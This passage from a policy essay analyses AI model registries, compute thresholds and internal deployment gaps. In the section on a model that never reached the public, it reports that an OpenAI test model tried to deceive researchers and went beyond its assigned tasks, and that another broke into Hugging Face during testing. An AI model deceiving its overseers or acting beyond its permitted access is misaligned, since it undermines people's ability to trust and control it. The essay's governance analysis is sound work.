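Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, shows how differently these rules treat the same piece of software. Meta disclosed that it has 405 billion parameters, another word for weights, and that its training text came to 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it:

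6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Rule | Trigger | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered, at 3.8 times the threshold |
| EU database | A high-risk use | Only a high-risk system built on it |
| US order, until January 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Not covered, at 38 percent of the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including retraining | Not covered |
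| China's registry | A public service that can influence opinion | Only if someone offers it to the public there |

Meta's hardware would not have triggered the American reporting requirement for computing clusters either. The company trained the model on up to 16,000 H100 chips, which together reach about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a sixth of the threshold. In the EU, Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply, the deadline in the Commission's general guidance on the Act for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. If a software company builds a CV-screening tool on Llama, the tool will need an entry in the EU database, but the entry need not mention Llama.

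xAI's Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI confidently placed above 10²⁶ FLOP, with an estimate of 4 to 5 × 10²⁶. It came out in February 2025, four weeks after the order that would have covered it ended. Epoch estimates that Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by December 2026 is uncertain, because most leading developers no longer disclose their training compute and SB 53 does not require them to. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that Epoch's database listed twelve models in April 2026, but linked that count to the EU's systemic-risk category, which starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch had already counted more than thirty models above 10²⁵ in mid-2025, so twelve is more plausibly the number above 10²⁶. The leading developers have released several larger generations of models since April.

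## The argument that registries are a foundation for oversight

Cheng and McKernon end their review for Convergence Analysis by predicting that registries will be a "foundational tool" for further AI regulation. They never set out the argument in full, but it can be pieced together from the review and the autumn proposal. A government has to identify models before it can regulate them, and a registry does this with little burden on developers or officials. Later rules can then refer to the entries, which lets a government demand a safety assessment before release, require more disclosure, link accident reports to particular models or have a dangerous one switched off. And drug regulation shows that this works, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on registries to control medicines.

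### The comparison with medicines

Medicines are the review's only precedent from another industry. Cheng and McKernon say drug registries typically require basic facts such as ingredients and dosage, clinical tests before release, and surveillance afterwards. They expect much of this to carry over to AI, including safety tests by independent outsiders. But only the basic facts are registration in the ordinary sense, and although patients could use them to check what they were taking, they couldn't learn from them whether it was safe. Patients are safer mainly because a company can't sell a new medicine unless the FDA approves it after judging the evidence from its trials.

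The history doesn't fit well either, because American drug regulation began with demanding requirements and added the registry later, the opposite of the order Cheng and McKernon expect for AI. In 1938 Congress began to require evidence of safety before a company could sell a new drug. It didn't require drug manufacturers to register with the FDA until 1962, or to list their products until 1972.

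A better precedent is REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which appears briefly in the autumn proposal as one of several examples. Companies must register every substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, but they need special authorisation only for substances of high concern. McKernon and colleagues want the same structure for AI, with registration for many products and permission for a few. However, REACH also requires companies to supply toxicological data, which chemists know how to produce, while AI developers have no tests of comparable reliability.

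For this reason, McKernon and colleagues reject licences and mandatory standards for now. They argue that such rules suit industries where people already know how to reduce the risks, whereas methods for testing and securing AI models are still immature. A licence would slow releases and antagonise companies in order to enforce standards whose effects nobody understands well.

McKernon and Cheng have mostly separated registration from licensing, though the change can look like a retreat from the review. They still list licensing among the things a registry could later support, and they want evaluations to become a condition of entry once good ones exist, but they changed the timetable. In March they expected independent safety testing to carry over from drug regulation more or less directly. By autumn they asked only that a developer hand over the results of whatever tests it had chosen to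 run. Registration would still become a licence if a model had to pass its evaluations to get an entry and businesses could use only models with entries.

### The registry proposal

Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly had already described the same two steps in July 2023, eight months before the review. They wanted national registries for models slightly above the level of GPT-4, and called registration a foundation for licensing wherever the public later saw a need for it. Developers would tell the government in confidence about a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model. Hadfield then co-wrote the 2024 proposal, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it.

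McKernon and colleagues give the registry four aims. It should let governments track the capabilities and risks of leading models, and identify the models that existing rules cover. It should let lawmakers write rules for particular kinds of model, such as those with biological capabilities. Running the registry should also build technical expertise in the civil service.

Developers would have to register a model before they gave the public access to it, if it met any one of these conditions:

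- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- its training data came to at least 10¹⁴ tokens;
- it uses at least 10¹² active parameters, meaning the parameters at work on an average token, since some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time;
- its training took at least 10²³ FLOP, and either most of its training data concerned a high-risk field or tests have shown that it makes dangerous work in such a field easier. The fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks and the ability of an AI to copy or improve itself.

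McKernon and colleagues offer these numbers as an example, chosen to leave out every model released before 2024. The conditions overlap less than they seem to, because a model can fall short on computing power and still have to be registered because of its training data. For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters and 10¹⁴ tokens of training data takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

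The last condition could cover many more models than the other three. A model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for a good home computer, takes about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. If tests showed that it made hacking easier, its developer would have to register it. Read literally, this condition could require universities and small companies to register many models, although McKernon and colleagues say they don't want to fill the registry with low-risk models.

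They also define when a changed model counts as new, which the review had left open. Developers may group similar models into a family and describe only its most capable members in full. A new version needs a full entry if it exceeds the family's best by 20 percent in size, training compute, amount of data or a tested dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer reports only its name. If the best model so far took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a successor at 2.3 × 10²⁶ needs only a name, and one at 2.5 × 10²⁶ needs a full entry.

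Unless officials compare each version with the last one that has a full entry, a developer could double training compute by raising it 19 percent four times in a row and never describe the result. A time limit helps limit this loophole, since a model released more than two years after the family's first registration has to start a new family. All entries also need checking twice a year.

McKernon and colleagues would enforce the registry mainly through customers. Businesses would have to check that any model above the thresholds is registered, much as banks must check who their clients are, and could be fined if they didn't. A public search page would show whether a model has an entry, but the rest of the registry would stay confidential. They expect developers to guarantee in their contracts that a model is registered or doesn't need to be. Relying on customers is one of the stronger parts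 of the proposal, because it gives a government some leverage over foreign developers through their customers in its own country. Developers who fail to register would also be fined, preferably a percentage of annual turnover. McKernon and colleagues don't name a percentage, but they cite fines of about 2 percent for Meta and 4.6 percent for Pfizer under other laws.

### A model that never reached the public

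The obvious objection to the first step of the argument is that governments can already identify the models that matter, because companies announce them, advertise them and sell access to them. A registry would add useful details such as training compute, but governments already know that ChatGPT exists. They can't see the models that companies keep to themselves, and a registry tied to public deployment leaves these out.

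GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026, is an example of the problem. It was meant to improve on GPT-6 Astra and do more without human help. In tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

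The registry proposal would never have required an entry for this model. OpenAI might have filed one voluntarily in September to be ready for the launch. Even after a launch, OpenAI might have had to register only the model's name, if the model exceeded GPT-6 Astra by less than 20 percent on every measure. The revoked American order, by contrast, would have required OpenAI to report its training plans and red-team test results if the training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

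OpenAI tested its model, found that it fell short and kept it from the public without a registry, so one could argue that no harm was done. But outsiders know about the decision only because the press reported it and OpenAI confirmed it. Another company could have said nothing and kept using such a model internally. Testing can also cause damage, as it did when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

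McKernon and colleagues recognize that a model can cause harm before its release, by escaping control during tests or through theft. They tie registration to deployment for practical reasons. Early in development, a company can't yet report a model's abilities or its total training compute. Laboratories also train many models that they never release, as OpenAI did with some of the GPT-3 family, and registering each of them would be a nuisance. Public release also exposes a model to many people who may misuse it. In the long run, McKernon and colleagues want governments to track models during development as well, but they think this would take far more staff and cooperation.

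The review's own examples from other industries support earlier registration. American drug companies must register a new drug with the FDA before clinical trials begin, pesticide makers must register before production, and nuclear plants must register before construction. McKernon and colleagues explain that in each case registration comes before the product can harm the public. By that standard, a model that can break into other companies' computers should be registered before its tests begin.

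Research since 2024 has made the gap look larger. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early overview of the subject, acknowledges that outsiders know little about how companies use their models internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why such use may be riskier than public use. Inside a company, a model often runs with fewer safeguards and with access to the company's code, and it may help to build the next model. Internal use also produces none of the signals, such as user complaints or independent researchers' tests, that might alert a regulator.

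Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem that supports the first step of the foundation argument. A regulator needs to know a model's training compute, abilities and use to determine whether a law covers it, but can demand this information only once it knows that the law applies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of September 2025, would let officials request a model's code, data and weights, but they would first have to know whom to ask. New York's registration of developers partly solves the problem by identifying the companies, but officials still won't know which models those companies run internally.

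The claim that governments can't regulate what they can't identify is most convincing for the models that the registry proposal leaves out. Requiring a short notice at the start of any training run above the threshold, and the full entry at release, would close much of this gap. The notice need not contain test results, so the objection that early information is unreliable mostly doesn't apply, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is too expensive to be a casual experiment. The full entry could later include some of what *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends disclosing about models in internal use, namely their capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance.

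### How much the entries would be worth

Training compute has become a weaker guide to ability since the proposal appeared, partly for a reason McKernon and colleagues had explained. They cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight to nine months. If that pace held, the requirement would have fallen to between an eighth and a tenth of its original level in the 27 months from September 2024 to December 2026. A developer could now match a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP with little more than 10²⁵, and stay out of the registry.

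The leading companies tend to spend such savings on still more capable models, so a fixed threshold should continue to catch them, but it misses the companies that reach the same level a year or two later. This may be acceptable for a registry meant to give early warning. It is a bigger problem for one meant to help enforce safety rules, because a dangerous ability is just as dangerous in a cheaper model. McKernon and colleagues want officials to keep adjusting the thresholds and eventually replace them with tests of models' abilities.

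Nearly everything in an entry would also come from the developer. McKernon and colleagues want the reported training compute to be within 10 percent of an independent assessment, but they leave audits for later, so it is unclear who would make that assessment. One of their examples of a large fine is Volkswagen's, for putting software in its cars to cheat emissions tests. The fine may have deterred others, but the case also shows large companies sometimes deceive regulators. Kwon and Casper see the same weakness in the Californian and New York laws, under which developers send officials summaries of their risk assessments rather than the underlying test data. The registry would be cheap partly because nobody would check much of it, and serious checks would cost more.

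Models also change between registry updates. Kwon and Casper give the example of an internal system that passes an assessment in January and is retrained daily in February, with each change too small to report. By March it may be a rather different system. A registry updated only twice a year could be months behind.

Some cities have kept registers of their own algorithms for years, and studying these would be a good way to learn how complete and current such entries are. New York began in 2019, when the mayor ordered city agencies to list the tools that help them make decisions. Amsterdam and Helsinki have registers too. McKernon and colleagues cite all three as precedents but offer no evidence on how well agencies comply, so the claim that a registry would be accurate as well as cheap has little support.

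Leaks are another worry. McKernon and colleagues point out that in 2015 hackers stole 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office, so they would leave the location of data centres and the details of their hardware out of the registry. But they would still collect the results of tests for dangerous abilities and descriptions of how each company protects its models from theft. A single database with this information about every leading developer would be very attractive to spies.

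A registry of models may also miss the agents built on them. Companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and one model can power thousands of them. Hadfield still argues for registering frontier models, but now also wants a separate registration and identification system for agents. The EU database offers little help with agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that nothing in the database ties an agent's behaviour to its entry, and that most agents probably fall outside the high-risk uses anyway.

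### Scaffolding for later rules

China offers the best evidence that later rules can build on a registry. Sheehan compares China's registry to scaffolding, since it is a standard tool that officials can include in each new regulation and refine as they go. When officials decided that the rules on synthetic content didn't deal well enough with chatbots, they drafted new rules but kept the existing registry. In a later paper, Sheehan calls the registry a "cornerstone" of Chinese AI governance and reports that regulators have also applied tools from the early rules to facial recognition.

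Sheehan is more cautious about the information companies disclose, which he thinks may or may not turn out to be useful. In his view, some of the value lay in the early meetings where company staff had to explain their algorithms to officials who barely understood them. He calls these meetings awkward but probably necessary, because officials got to know the companies and found out what they themselves didn't know. This supports McKernon and colleagues, who want the government to run the registry rather than outsource it, so that its own staff gain the experience. It also partly answers the objection that officials lack the expertise to run a registry, though it means the first years may produce little useful oversight.

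The Chinese example is less reassuring for anyone who fears that registration is a first step towards heavier rules. Within about two years of the registry's launch, the filing for public chatbots had turned into something close to a licence. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also say it could make possible licences, compulsory off-switches and, in extreme cases, a pause in a model's development. In the review, Cheng and McKernon had called registries a tool for governments to "proactively enforce long-term control over AI development", so developers have some reason to doubt the denial.

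Lawmakers can't remove this risk without losing the benefit, because a registry that makes good rules easier to add does the same for bad ones. They can, however, write into the law that officials may refuse an entry only if it is incomplete, so that any stricter condition needs a new law. China's rules on recommendation algorithms contain this limit, but the stricter filing for chatbots developed in practice anyway. The limit would probably be more effective in a country where companies can expect to win in court against the regulator.

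Even in China, though, oversight began before the registry opened, with a security assessment introduced more than three years earlier, in 2018. The EU already supervises large models without a public list of them, and California regulates frontier developers with no registry at all. Kwon and Casper note that California assumes its officials will work out which companies the law covers. That is easy while a few well-known companies build the largest models, but it will become harder as more developers cross the threshold or don't release their best models.
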